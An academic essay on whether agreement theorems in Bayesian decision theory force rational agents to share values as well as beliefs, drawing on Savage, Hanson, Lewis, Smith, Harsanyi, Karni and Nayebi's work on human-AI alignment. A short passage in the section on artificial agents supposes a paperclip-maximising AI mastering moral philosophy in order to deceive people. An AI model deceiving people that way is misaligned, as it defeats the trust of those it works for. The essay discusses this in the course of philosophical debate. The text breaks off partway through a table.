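If beliefs and values are separate in the way this argument requires, there should be a good reason for treating them differently. Savage's theory starts from one person's preferences among possible acts. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, she acts as though she were maximising expected utility, with a probability function and a utility function that can both be worked out from her choices. The theory treats each person separately, and nothing in it requires Ann and Ben to have the same probabilities, any more than the same utilities. Yet economists tend to give everybody the same prior while letting utility functions differ. Morris asks why they accepted that utilities were personal but not probabilities.

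Convenience is one possible reason to assume that people share priors but not utilities. An economist who can give people any priors she likes can explain almost any behaviour, and so explains very little. But the same is true of utilities. Gary Becker and George Stigler made that complaint in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) and proposed treating tastes as stable and much the same for everyone. On their account, a music lover has much the same tastes as other people, but gets more out of each hour of music because she has listened to more of it. Their proposal is a method for explaining behaviour, and they did not claim that unusual tastes are irrational.

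A better answer is that a probability can be more or less accurate. If Ann puts the chance of a flood at 0.05 and Ben puts it at 0.2, each has to think the other's number is a worse guide to what will happen. But if Ann values the valley at 10 and Ben values it at 30, neither has to think the other is mistaken. This answer assumes that we can use people's choices to separate their probabilities from their utilities, which is difficult if the worth of a prize can vary with the state of the world.

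Aumann's own change of mind was about probabilities. He told Berk and van Binsbergen that he had once written a paper about games in which players base their moves on something like the next election. The players give its outcome different probabilities, so both can expect to come out ahead. He then asked himself whether two people could really hold such different opinions and know it. He decided that they couldn't, and this led to the theorem. It would have made little sense for him to raise the same doubt about the players' goals, because in rock, paper, scissors, which he used to explain the idea, there is no game unless each player wants to beat the other.

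### Whether the argument about origins applies to tastes

Hanson's argument about where priors come from is the hardest challenge to this answer, because tastes have causes too. If it would be unreasonable for someone to stay more optimistic than their sister because of chance differences in their genes, it may seem just as unreasonable for them to keep a love of valleys that arose the same way.

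Wei Dai, who raised the robot example against Hanson's condition, pressed this point with an analogy to Hanson's pre-priors. His example is a person who doesn't yet know which utility function he will receive. Finding out gives him information, and information does not change utilities. So every version of him, whatever genes he might have inherited, would have to keep the utility function he had before finding out, and they would all share one. Dai thought this absurd and counted it against Hanson's condition. The argument is awkward for anyone who says the theorems leave values unconstrained because utilities don't depend on evidence, since here the same premise makes values uniform.

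Hanson rejected the extension, replying that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the person and may reasonably change with her. Demski shares the intuition. He thinks two people who find that their beliefs differ only through genetic chance can reasonably do something like average them, but that the same doesn't hold for values. He adds that the line between beliefs and preferences is somewhat fuzzy.

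Hanson's paper deals only with priors, but one can infer from it why the argument should not extend to values. A person with an unusual prior is under pressure because she has to believe that it would, in Hanson's words, "track truth", which is a claim about the world that she may have good reason to doubt.

A taste puts no such pressure on the person who has it. Coriander tastes of soap to some people, partly because of their genes. A man who dislikes it can accept that he would have enjoyed it with his sister's genes. He doesn't have to believe that people tend to be born with the dislike in places where coriander is worse, because his dislike isn't an estimate of how good coriander is. He and his sister can agree on exactly how he came by the taste, and he can still refuse to eat coriander. Hanson's condition on priors equates two probabilities of the same event, so it doesn't apply to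 a taste, which isn't a probability of any event.

The inference is less secure for moral values. People are often more troubled to learn that a different upbringing would have given them the opposite moral view than to learn the same about their taste in food, perhaps because they regard the moral view as a belief that could be mistaken. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, such a view can be correct or mistaken, and Hanson's question about origins applies to it. Cowen and Hanson say that the theory of disagreement can cover morality when people believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. Ann and Ben might then have to agree on how wrong it would be to destroy the valley. Even then, Ben could want to keep the valley more than Ann does, unless anyone who is rational and knows what is right must also want it.

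## The case that rational agents would come to share values

People who expect rational agents to share values accept that Aumann's proof does not involve utility. They argue that values depend on things agents can work out by reasoning, such as moral facts or the consequences of actions. If they are right, agents who reason well would come to want the same things, or would at least agree about what is worth wanting.

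### Moral claims as facts

A moral realist thinks that "it would be wrong to destroy the valley" is true or false whatever anyone thinks or wants. If so, Ann and Ben can each give that claim a probability, as they can with "the dam would hold". Cowen and Hanson noted that the theory of disagreement then covers morality too. If Ann and Ben share a prior, they cannot have common knowledge that she gives the claim a probability of 0.3 and he gives it 0.9.

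Aumann's model is hard to apply to morality if, as many realists think, basic moral truths hold in every possible world. On their view, cruelty is wrong in every world, unlike the number of people living in a valley, which varies. In the model, everyone must give probability 1 to a claim that is true in every state and probability 0 to a claim that is false in every state. So nobody in the model can be unsure whether cruelty is wrong, and no two people can disagree about it. The same problem arises in mathematics. Someone who has not worked out the billionth digit of pi can sensibly give each digit a probability of 1/10, but a perfect Bayesian would have to be certain of the right one.

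Cowen and Hanson mention one remedy, which is to add "impossible possible states" to the model. These are states that could not really occur but that an agent cannot rule out, such as one in which the billionth digit is 4 and another in which it is 5. Aumann's proof still works if the agents have a common prior over these states too. This is a strong assumption for morality, because it requires Ann and Ben to agree at the start on the probability of every moral theory.

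Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) models agents with limited computing power. A *Bayesian wannabe* wants her estimates to be as close as possible to those she would have as a perfect Bayesian, but she can't do all the calculations, so her estimate is the Bayesian one plus some error.

Aumann's averaging step shows why this matters. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate of some quantity is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6. Let m be the average of that quantity over the common-knowledge cell, according to their common prior. Without errors, both estimates would equal m, so Ann's errors must average 0.9 − m over the cell and Ben's must average 0.6 − m. Ann and Ben each act as though their own errors average zero, and they cannot both be right. Each average error is the same in every state of the cell, so nothing that Ann or Ben has privately observed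 about the world bears on it.

Hanson proves that if Bayesian wannabes agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. Cowen and Hanson conclude that wannabes who would never openly disagree about a quantity that is the same in every state cannot openly disagree about any matter of fact.

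A necessary moral truth is also the same in every state, so Hanson's approach can treat moral uncertainty as uncertainty about the result of reasoning that nobody can finish. But his theorem shows only that if wannabes agree about everything that is the same in every state, they will agree about the rest. It therefore assumes agreement about basic moral truths rather than proving it.

Cowen and Hanson have a separate argument for agreement about such things. A person's estimate depends partly on her style of analysis, the assumptions she happened to make and what she was recently thinking about. If she doesn't know which of these is most reliable, she should average over many of them, and another person's opinion comes from a different set. This is good advice for two people who have tried to calculate the same digit of pi, but weaker advice for Ben if he thinks that Ann's way of thinking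 about valleys misses what matters. The two people calculating pi can test their methods on problems whose answers they both know, but Ann and Ben may not agree on enough moral answers to do the same.

Even if moral claims can be true, ideal reasoners might not all find the truth. In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis defends what he calls *divergentism*, the view that a moral claim can be true for everyone alike, yet two people who have all the relevant information and reason without error may still disagree about it. He has in mind theories on which moral truth depends on human responses or conventions, such as what idealised deliberators would accept. The rules that determine moral truth on these theories may be indefinite enough for two careful people to apply them differently. His argument does not apply to realists who think moral truths are independent of all human responses, but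 they still have to explain how reasoning would lead everyone to those truths.

### Whether people want what they believe to be good

Even if Ann and Ben came to agree about how good it would be to save the valley, they would want it equally only if rational people want things to the degree that they believe them to be good. David Lewis called a simple version of this idea the Desire-as-Belief thesis and tried to refute it. His *Desire as Belief* (1988) defends Hume's view that beliefs do not move anyone to act without a desire. He published a simpler proof against the thesis in 1996, and Hájek and Pettit explain both proofs in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004).

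The proof measures desire on a scale from 0 to 1. Write V(A) for how much a person desires that A be true, and G for the claim that A would be good. The thesis is that, for any rational person,

V(A) = P(G)

Lewis also assumed that learning A does not change how much a person desires A. After she learns A, her probability for G is P(G | A), so by the thesis her desire for A is now P(G | A). Since her desire has not changed, P(G) must equal P(G | A), which means A and G must be independent and stay independent whatever else she learns.

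That requirement is too strong. Suppose A is the claim that the valley survives. Ben treats A and G as independent and gives each a probability of 1/2. He then learns from a reliable source that at least one is true.

| Valley survives (A) | Survival would be good (G) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| yes | no | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| no | yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| no | no | 1/4 | 0 |

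Ben's probability for G has risen to 2/3, but his probability for G given that the valley survives is still 1/2. The thesis alone requires him to desire the valley's survival to degree 2/3. Combined with Lewis's other assumption, it requires degree 1/2. Lewis concluded that nobody can satisfy the thesis while continuing to update as a Bayesian.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, a 2015 paper on Lewis's argument, rejects the assumption that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be. News that a person already expects is worth little. If Ben thinks the world is better by 20 units if the valley survives, and he gives it an even chance of surviving, then the news that it will survive improves his expectations by 10 units. If he is already 90 per cent sure, the news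 improves them by 2 units, and if he is certain, it does not improve them at all. So Lewis's assumption is false in his own framework. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis's proof depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

Lewis defended the assumption by arguing that if a possibility is described in complete detail, including what would be good if it came about, then a person's opinions about goodness can't affect how she values it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* replies that such a description would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone who believes that rain tomorrow would be good need not accept that such self-referring claims exist, so she need not accept Lewis's assumption.

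But the same paper gives a different reason to reject the simple thesis. Two friends fall overboard and will drown without help. You are almost certain that saving the first would be good, and equally certain about the second. You want to save both about twice as much as you want to save just one. According to the thesis, your probability that saving both is good should then be about twice your probability that saving one is good, which would be well above 1. To avoid this, your probability that saving one friend is good could be no higher than about one half. With six friends in the water, it could be no higher than about one in six.

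The example shows that goodness has to come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its *expected* goodness. If Ben thinks the valley's survival is equally likely to have a value of 10 or 30, he should desire it to degree 20. Broome argues that this principle is consistent with decision theory, and *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* reaches the same conclusion, so long as the contents of claims about value can vary.

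Even if Ann and Ben agree about expected goodness, they may not want the same things. Broome thinks Humeans should accept his principle as readily as their opponents do, because it leaves open what "good" means. If a good outcome for Ben is one that satisfies his considered desires, he and Ann can both follow the principle and still want different things.

Hájek and Pettit's own reply to Lewis raises the same problem. They let the claim that A is good vary with the state of mind of the person considering it. This blocks Lewis's proofs, which hold the claim fixed while the person's probabilities change. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make the claim a claim about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply succeeds even if it is easy, and that several established moral theories already make "right" or "good" depend on the agent.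 Their reply may rescue a link between belief and desire, but it is not enough for shared values, because Ann and Ben could agree on what is good-for-Ann and good-for-Ben and still quarrel about the dam.

A realist can therefore accept Lewis's proof and still hold that rational people want whatever is objectively good. But decision theory does not support that view. If Ann believes that saving the valley would be objectively good but doesn't want to save it, she breaks no law of probability and may still maximise her expected utility. To call her irrational, the realist has to add a requirement to decision theory.

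### Whether full rationality would make desires converge

The philosopher Michael Smith offered such a requirement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He took what is desirable to be what everyone would want if they were fully rational, rather than starting from moral facts that people have to discover and then be moved by. A fully rational person, in his sense, has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly. Smith accepted most of Williams's account of deliberation, but added that she should also make her desires more general, coherent and unified. He claimed that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, and that there is some ground for confidence that they would.

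*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) examines both. The obvious objection is that no amount of reasoning will make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answered by counting a person's tastes among her circumstances. He preferred beer to wine, but he could agree that if he preferred wine, a local bar's selling good wine would give him a reason to go there. Two people with opposite tastes can therefore agree about what to do in each set of circumstances.

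Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes, but points out that people also have what the philosopher Allan Gibbard called *ideals*. Gibbard disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also wanted not to be cruel, even if he came to enjoy cruelty. If Ben's love of the valley is a taste, Ann can agree that she would want to save the valley if she shared that taste. If it is an ideal, Ben now wants the valley saved even if he later stops caring about it, and Ann has to share the ideal before they converge.

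For Smith to be right, then, all fully rational people must agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and they must have the same ideals. This requirement extends well beyond morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they someday stop caring about fashion, but they don't think everyone else should dress fashionably. Full rationality would have to remove every personal ideal of this kind.

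Convergence in Smith's sense could also leave people in conflict, because it means that they would have desires of the same form, each about herself. In Sobel's example, every fully rational agent wants only her own pleasure, so they have all converged but would still compete for the last slice of cake.

Sobel also rejects Smith's arguments that reasons require convergence. Smith argued that without it, people discussing reasons would be talking about different things, since each would mean reasons relative to herself. But two people can argue about whether Ann has a reason to build the dam, and on a Humean view one of them is right, because there is a fact about what Ann would want after deliberating properly. Smith also argued that a desire other rational people would not share is arbitrary and can't justify anything. Sobel replies that someone who happens to prefer chocolate has a reason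 to choose it, and a Humean thinks all reasons are like this.

In a 1999 essay on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Gibbard described a person who would defeat Smith's hope of convergence. His Caligula wants above all to maximise the suffering of others, and he is ideally coherent. He makes no factual mistakes, plans perfectly and has no desire that conflicts with this aim. Sharon Street collected several such characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) and called them "ideally coherent eccentrics". The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he knows how much it will hurt.

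Parfit thought this man irrational, since the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. Street thinks that he and Caligula could have good reason, by their own standards, to do what they want. In her view, they seem mistaken mainly because we picture an ordinary human being with one strange opinion. A person who was really coherent in this way would be so unlike us that calling them mistaken is much less convincing.

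Parfit's charge is plausible, but it depends on a judgment about what is worth caring about rather than on any incoherence. If we built that judgment into the definition of rationality, rational agents would share values by definition. Sobel notes that Smith's claim was interesting because he avoided doing this. Smith described a procedure that did not favour any particular desires and predicted that everyone who followed it would end up with the same ones.

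Smith has since given up that argument, writing in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that the route he took in the book "leads to a dead end". He now starts from what it is to be an agent, which he argues anyone can know by reflection. A person who asks what she can know performs a mental act, and in answering she learns that she exists. She could not do this, Smith argues, unless she were an agent in a causally ordered world, able to learn about it and to satisfy her desires in it. He thinks that all such agents are subject to moral requirements, and that an ideal agent would want to help people use these two abilities and would not want to interfere with them.

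This gives everyone a source of shared aims that doesn't depend on what they happen to want, and it improves on predicting where deliberation will lead. The hard step is from having these abilities to caring about other people's. Caligula can learn about the world and satisfy his desires as well as anyone. Smith can reply that Caligula is not an ideal agent, but this leaves open why Caligula should want to be one.

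### Extended preferences

Harsanyi, whose work gave Aumann the case for common priors, also proposed a way for people with different tastes to share a ranking of outcomes. Ben loves the valley because of his genes, upbringing and experiences. If Ann had had the same genes, upbringing and experiences, she would love it as he does. The same laws therefore describe how such causes produce preferences in everyone. Harsanyi inferred that people share *extended preferences*, which rank combinations of an outcome and a person, such as being Ann with the dam or being Ben without it. People could then judge a policy impartially by imagining that they had an equal chance of being anyone it affected.

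Harsanyi's view is more appealing than the single shared utility function that Dai thought absurd, because Ben can keep his love of the valley. He and others need only agree on how to rank whole lives, including the tastes of the people who live them.

Broome states his objection in the title of a 1993 paper, *A Cause of Preference Is Not an Object of Preference*. The laws that produce Ben's preferences imply that anyone with Ben's history would prefer the valley to the dam, but not that anyone prefers being Ben with the valley to being Ann with the dam. Ben's history causes his preferences, but neither he nor anyone else need have preferences about that history. People can therefore agree completely about how tastes arise and still rank lives differently.

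Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, shows that the mathematics goes wrong when we add different people's utilities. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number does not change any choice she would make for herself, so her preferences do not determine which number to use. But the number matters when we add her utilities to someone else's. With a flood probability of 0.2, Ann and Ben each expect to lose 20 units without the dam. With it, Ann loses 10 and Ben loses 30. The totals are 40 either way, so an impartial judge who adds them up is indifferent. If we double all of Ben's numbers, the totals are 60 without the dam and 70 with it, and the judge rejects the dam. If we halve them, the totals are 30 and 25, and the judge wants it built. If we made everyone else's numbers small enough, one person's preferences could determine all of the judge's choices.

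Hammond proposes to set the scales by letting the imagined chooser also choose the probabilities of becoming each person. Her answers would show, for example, how much extra chance of being Ann would make up for a worse outcome if she turned out to be Ben. The scales would then depend on her answers, and another chooser could answer differently. Hammond therefore describes Harsanyi's claim that everyone would use the same function as spurious. Hammond also suggests that a person's type could be both a cause and an object of preference. Even if Ann and Ben agreed on all the causes, they could still disagree about whose life is better.

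### Moral disputes as factual disputes

Another group of philosophers thinks that people largely share basic values and that most moral disputes come from mistakes about ordinary facts. If so, the agreement theorems would matter for morality even without a theory of moral truth, because settling the facts would settle those disputes. The moral realists Richard Boyd, David Brink and Russ Shafer-Landau have all defended versions of this view. Ralph Wedgwood gives the example of Aristotle, who thought some forms of slavery were just. Aristotle believed that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their interest, and any educated person can now learn that this is false.

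The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes several additions to this account. Some disagreements may be only apparent, as when two societies accept the same basic principle but their conditions make polygamy acceptable in only one of them. Self-interest distorts moral beliefs, because people resist views that would condemn what they want to do. Some people have not thought about the question systematically. Parfit suggested that it was too early to give up hope of convergence because philosophers had done secular moral reasoning for only a short time.

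Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that factual mistakes explain far less than this, because many beliefs that look factual have moral content. For example, the twelfth-century French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He was addressing Jewish readers, so he can't have thought them incapable of understanding him. He doubted their humanity because they denied the divinity of Jesus, and he was right that they denied it. So his disagreement with a modern reader is a moral one about how to regard people who deny it.

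Smyth also argues that people often find factual reasons for a moral view after they have formed it. Someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches because they disgust him may say that they spread disease, but he would probably still want to exterminate them if he learned that they didn't. Smyth thinks the death penalty is similar. People argue about whether it deters crime, but few would change sides if they turned out to be wrong about that. He cites research that links support for the death penalty to retributive emotions.

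Smyth borrows from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgments. Smyth supposes, for illustration, that it produces 75 per cent of them. Both sides of a dispute would then rely on intuition 56 per cent of the time, and both would rely on factual beliefs only 6 per cent of the time. In the remaining 38 per cent, only one side would rely on factual beliefs, and correcting them would sometimes help. The calculation also assumes that the two sides' beliefs are independent. Still, if Haidt is even roughly right, many moral disputes would remain after both sides shared all the facts.

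In his 1954 study of the Hopi, Richard Brandt found differences in moral attitudes between them and white Americans that he could not explain by different factual beliefs. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white people in the American South were more accepting than Northerners of violent responses to insults. They traced this to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violence protected a man's cattle. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively conclude that this disagreement might survive full information. Critics reply that neither group had tried to make its moral beliefs systematic and coherent.

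Moral philosophers have tried to study the relevant facts and correct their biases, which makes their disagreements harder to explain away. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, describes them as excellent moral inquirers who have more time for this than almost anyone. They agree that pain is bad and that skin colour is no reason to harm someone, but they disagree about abortion, eating meat, capital punishment and whether consequences alone make an act right.

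Sampson nonetheless defends realism. One argument against it relies on *conciliationism*, an informal relative of the agreement theorems. Conciliationism is the view that when people find that someone equally able disagrees with them, they should suspend judgment or move a long way towards the other's opinion. Philosophers would then have to suspend judgment about most interesting moral questions. Sampson replies that equally able philosophers also disagree about conciliationism, so by its own standard nobody should be confident in it. He thinks arguments from disagreement generally undermine themselves in this way.

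This may entitle a philosopher to keep her moral beliefs when an equally able person disagrees, but it doesn't support the claim that the two would come to agree. If Sampson is right, some people may know moral truths that others who have reasoned just as carefully continue to reject.

Neither side can settle the matter by citing what real people agree or disagree about. Smyth holds that actual disagreement is no evidence about whether ideal reasoners would disagree, because we cannot know what they would believe. By the same standard, growing agreement about slavery or women's rights is no evidence that ideal reasoners would agree.

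### Recent arguments about artificial agents

Critics of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis have recently returned to the idea that values can be discovered. One argument concerns goals whose content an agent has to find out. An AI system asked to promote human flourishing, unlike one asked to make paperclips, has no clear test of success, so it has to investigate what flourishing consists of. Two capable systems with this goal might start with different ideas of flourishing and reason their way to the same one. But they shared a goal from the start, so this convergence is consistent with Bostrom's thesis. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to care what the investigation finds.

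A bolder argument is that a system intelligent enough to discover new mathematics would also discover moral truths and act on them. Aaronson has questioned Bostrom's picture, in which a paperclip maximiser could master all of moral philosophy to deceive people better, yet never use it to question its own goal. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is obvious. His doubt is reasonable, since we have little experience of minds that understand moral arguments well but are wholly unmoved by them. Still, the argument holds only if good reasoning leads to moral truth from any starting point and knowing that truth makes an agent want to act on it. If reasoning mainly makes an agent's existing views more coherent, an agent that starts with very strange views may end with views that are more coherent but still very strange.

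Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, ask in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) whether most people would eventually come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They think this unlikely, even with advanced AI to help people reason. If there are moral truths, people might learn them and not care. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start from different views to reach the same one after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that present agreement is a good guide to future agreement, because people with very different final values all want things like health, wealth and security, which are useful for almost any purpose.

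*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the agreement theorems to study whether AI systems can come to share human aims. The model has M tasks and N agents, some human and some AI. Each task has an objective, which might be helpfulness, honesty or privacy, expressed as a function that scores every possible state between 0 and 1. The agents may have different priors. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

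Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, N agents need to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε) to agree on M objectives to within ε. This minimum grows tenfold with ten times as many objectives and fourfold with twice as many agents. Perfect Bayesians can always reach agreement. Their messages narrow down the possible states until their beliefs fit a common prior, and they then continue much as in Aaronson's protocol. Nayebi also considers two agents with limited computing power, a common prior and one objective, who must behave somewhat like perfect Bayesians and agree only to within 1/2, half of the time. The bound on the number of basic steps they need has about 19 trillion digits. Nayebi concludes that trying to give AI systems all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of values.

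In these results, the agents estimate objectives but do not choose which ones to pursue. The score of each state is the same for every agent, and they differ only in how likely they think each state is. If we entered Ann's and Ben's utilities, suitably rescaled, as two objectives, then after enough messages they would approximately agree on how well the dam serves each one. They would still have to decide which objective to follow, and the model has no step for that. Nayebi notes that the framework also covers agreement about the best action, but "best" means best according to a utility function fixed in advance for the task. To draw up the short list that Nayebi recommends, Ann and Ben would have to settle their disagreement about the valley before the model could begin.

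## Whether beliefs and values can be told apart

To say that the agreement theorems constrain beliefs but not values is to assume that Ann's probabilities and utilities are separate facts about her. Decision theorists usually infer both from her choices, but very different pairs of probabilities and utilities can explain the same choices. If choices are the only evidence, it may be a matter of convention whether two people who bet differently disagree about the world or want different things.

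### State-dependent utility

Suppose a bet pays Ann one amount in state 1 and another in state 2. On one description, she thinks the two states are equally likely but values money twice as much in state 1. On another, she gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 and values money equally in both states. The table shows her expected gain from three bets.

| Bet | States equally likely, money counts double in state 1 | Probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, money counts equally |
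|---|---|---|
| Win 6 in state 1, lose 10 in state 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Win 5 in state 1, lose 10 in state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Win 4 in state 1, lose 10 in state 2 | −1 | −2/3 |

The last column is always two-thirds of the one before it. Ann would therefore accept and rank bets the same way under either description, so no bet on these states can show which description is right.

The first description gives Ann a *state-dependent utility function*, in which the utility of the same prize varies with the state. With any number of states, we can redescribe her in the same way by choosing a positive number for each state, multiplying the state's probability by it, and dividing all the utilities in that state by it. We then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Ann still ranks every bet as before, because expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, and the rescaling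 multiplies every expected utility by the same positive constant.

Savage's theory derives a single probability function from a person's preferences, but it needs a convention to avoid this problem. Karni (2007) points out in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* that the function is unique only if we take a prize to be worth the same in every state. Savage's axioms don't imply that it is, and no choice his theory considers could test it. The axioms do require Ann to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but she could always prefer more money to less and still value an extra dollar twice as much in one state as in another.

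Aumann raised the problem of telling beliefs and values apart in a letter to Savage of 8 January 1971, five years before he published the agreement theorem. Savage agreed that it was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, quotes this reply and adapts an example from the correspondence. A neurological illness has left a man paralysed, and he may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she would enjoy money much more if he recovered and they could spend it together. If a dollar would then be worth 81 times as much to her, her indifference means that she puts his chance of recovering at only 10 per cent.

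An insurer can use either figure to predict which policies she will buy, but someone who wants to know what she expects to happen to her husband needs the one that matches her actual belief.

This ambiguity also affects whether people have a common prior. In the earlier betting example, Bob's beliefs fitted a prior on which all four states were equally likely, but Ann's did not. Suppose instead that Ann also thinks the four states equally likely, but money is worth twice as much to her in state 1 as in any other. She will make the same bets, including the one that both of them expected to win, but now they have a common prior. In state 1, when both know that the state is 1 or 4, Ann's probability for state 1 was 2/3 and Bob's was 1/2, and now both are 1/2. The betting test can therefore show that people have different priors only if we already know how much money is worth to each of them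 in each state.

Cowen and Hanson acknowledge in a footnote that any prior will predict a person's choices as well as any other, provided that we change her state-dependent utilities to match. One could therefore argue that giving everybody the same prior is just a convention of our language. The exception is when Ann assigns probability zero to a state and Bob does not. No rescaling will then make their priors match, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

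### Learning more from choices

Karni shows that new evidence does not separate beliefs from values if all we can observe is bets, even though it should change only beliefs. Suppose Ann sees evidence that is twice as likely in state 2 as in state 1. If she began at 1/2 and 1/2, she moves to 1/3 and 2/3, and money still counts double in state 1. If she began at 2/3 and 1/3, she moves to 1/2 and 1/2, and money still counts equally in both states. Either way, she will now accept a bet whenever she would win more in state 1 than she would lose in state 2.

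Karni's solution is to study people who can influence what happens as well as bet on it, such as someone who chooses both a diet and a life-insurance policy. In his example, three boats race, and the owner of one can't watch his skipper train the crew, so he pays the skipper according to where the boat finishes. The owner knows how the skipper would choose between contracts and assumes the skipper shares his probabilities. In fact the skipper is more pessimistic, and money is worth more to him if he wins. These two differences cancel out in every choice the skipper has made so far, so the owner can still write a contract that gets him to train the crew hard.

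Then another boat withdraws, and the owner's boat can no longer finish third. Both men update correctly and agree to a new contract.

| Chance of winning | Owner's probabilities | Skipper's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal, light training | 25% | 7% |
| Before the withdrawal, hard training | 67% | 30% |
| After the withdrawal, light training | 43% | 16% |
| After the withdrawal, hard training | 80% | 50% |

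The owner calculates that the new contract pays just enough for the skipper to prefer hard training. But under the skipper's actual probabilities and utilities, light training has an expected utility of 16.59 and hard training 16.47, so he trains lightly. The owner's assumption of a common prior was harmless until the news arrived, when it led him to offer a contract that didn't get him the hard training he expected.

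The false description fails because rescaling a person's probabilities also changes how much he seems to have at stake in each course of action. This change did not show in the owner's description before the withdrawal, but the news altered the stakes of light and hard training by different amounts. Karni proves that if the possible observations are varied enough, only one set of probabilities fits a person's choices both before and after every possible piece of news.

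His proof depends on defining a Bayesian as someone whose probabilities change when she learns something while everything else about her preferences stays the same. So he can separate beliefs from values only by assuming that learning never changes values. This assumption is standard, but a critic who doubts that beliefs and values are separate need not accept it.

Tsakas surveys other kinds of evidence that economists have tried. Some economists ask people what they would choose if the states had given probabilities, but the answers are only hypothetical. Karni proposed in 1999 to offer rewards large enough to outweigh whatever else a person has at stake in the outcome, which would be ruinously expensive with real money. Jay Lu's more recent method uses how people's choices vary with the information they receive, and may need a lot of data.

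Tsakas's own method has the wife bet on something she doesn't care about. Suppose she learns that her husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a trial, and that nobody will tell her which. Once she knows whether he has recovered, it makes no difference to her which one he took. A bet about the drug that pays only if he recovers therefore reveals her probabilities without distortion, and so does one that pays only if he doesn't. Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he took the drug at 80 per cent if he recovered and at 40 per cent if he did not. To fit with the even chance of receiving the drug, her overall probability that he recovers must be 25 per cent. Her probabilities are then:

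| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he took the placebo, his chance of recovery is 0.05 out of 0.50, or 10 per cent. A placebo shouldn't affect his chances, so this is also what she believed before she heard of the trial. Anyone who still says she believed 90 per cent must also say she puts the chance he got the drug at about 79 per cent, although she knows it was 50 per cent.

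That is a strong reason to reject the 90 per cent figure, but it relies on assumptions that can't be checked from her choices. She must believe the stated odds and regard the placebo as irrelevant to his recovery, and she must not care about the drug for its own sake. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. He also assumes that she has an actual belief to discover, but notes that someone who thinks beliefs are only a way of summarising choices could accept the same mathematics.

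### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

In Savage's theory, a person compares every possible way of attaching prizes to states, including some that could never be arranged. She might have to consider a bet that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin controls the weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used against Desire-as-Belief, avoids such bets. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In this theory, a person ranks propositions, such as "I go for a swim", instead of treating states and prizes separately, and each proposition has both a probability and a utility. If a proposition can come true in two mutually exclusive ways, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

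Because the theory uses fewer comparisons, it pins down less. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out how much freedom is left. Measure utility so that a proposition certain to be true has a utility of 0, and write P(A) and U(A) for the probability and utility of A. The following pair then gives exactly the same preferences:

new P(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × U(A))

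new U(A) = a × U(A) / (1 + c × U(A))

Here a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps 1 + c × U(A) above zero for every proposition. Propositions with higher old utilities also have higher new ones, so their ranking stays the same. If c is positive, good possibilities become more likely, and bad ones become less likely but worse. If c is negative, the reverse happens.

An example from Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* shows how strange the results can be. A traveller can go left or right. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She thinks the two worlds equally likely and has no idea yet which way she will go, so each combination has probability 1/4. The last two columns apply Broome's formulas with a = 1 and c = −1/2.

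| What happens | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the city | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 2 |
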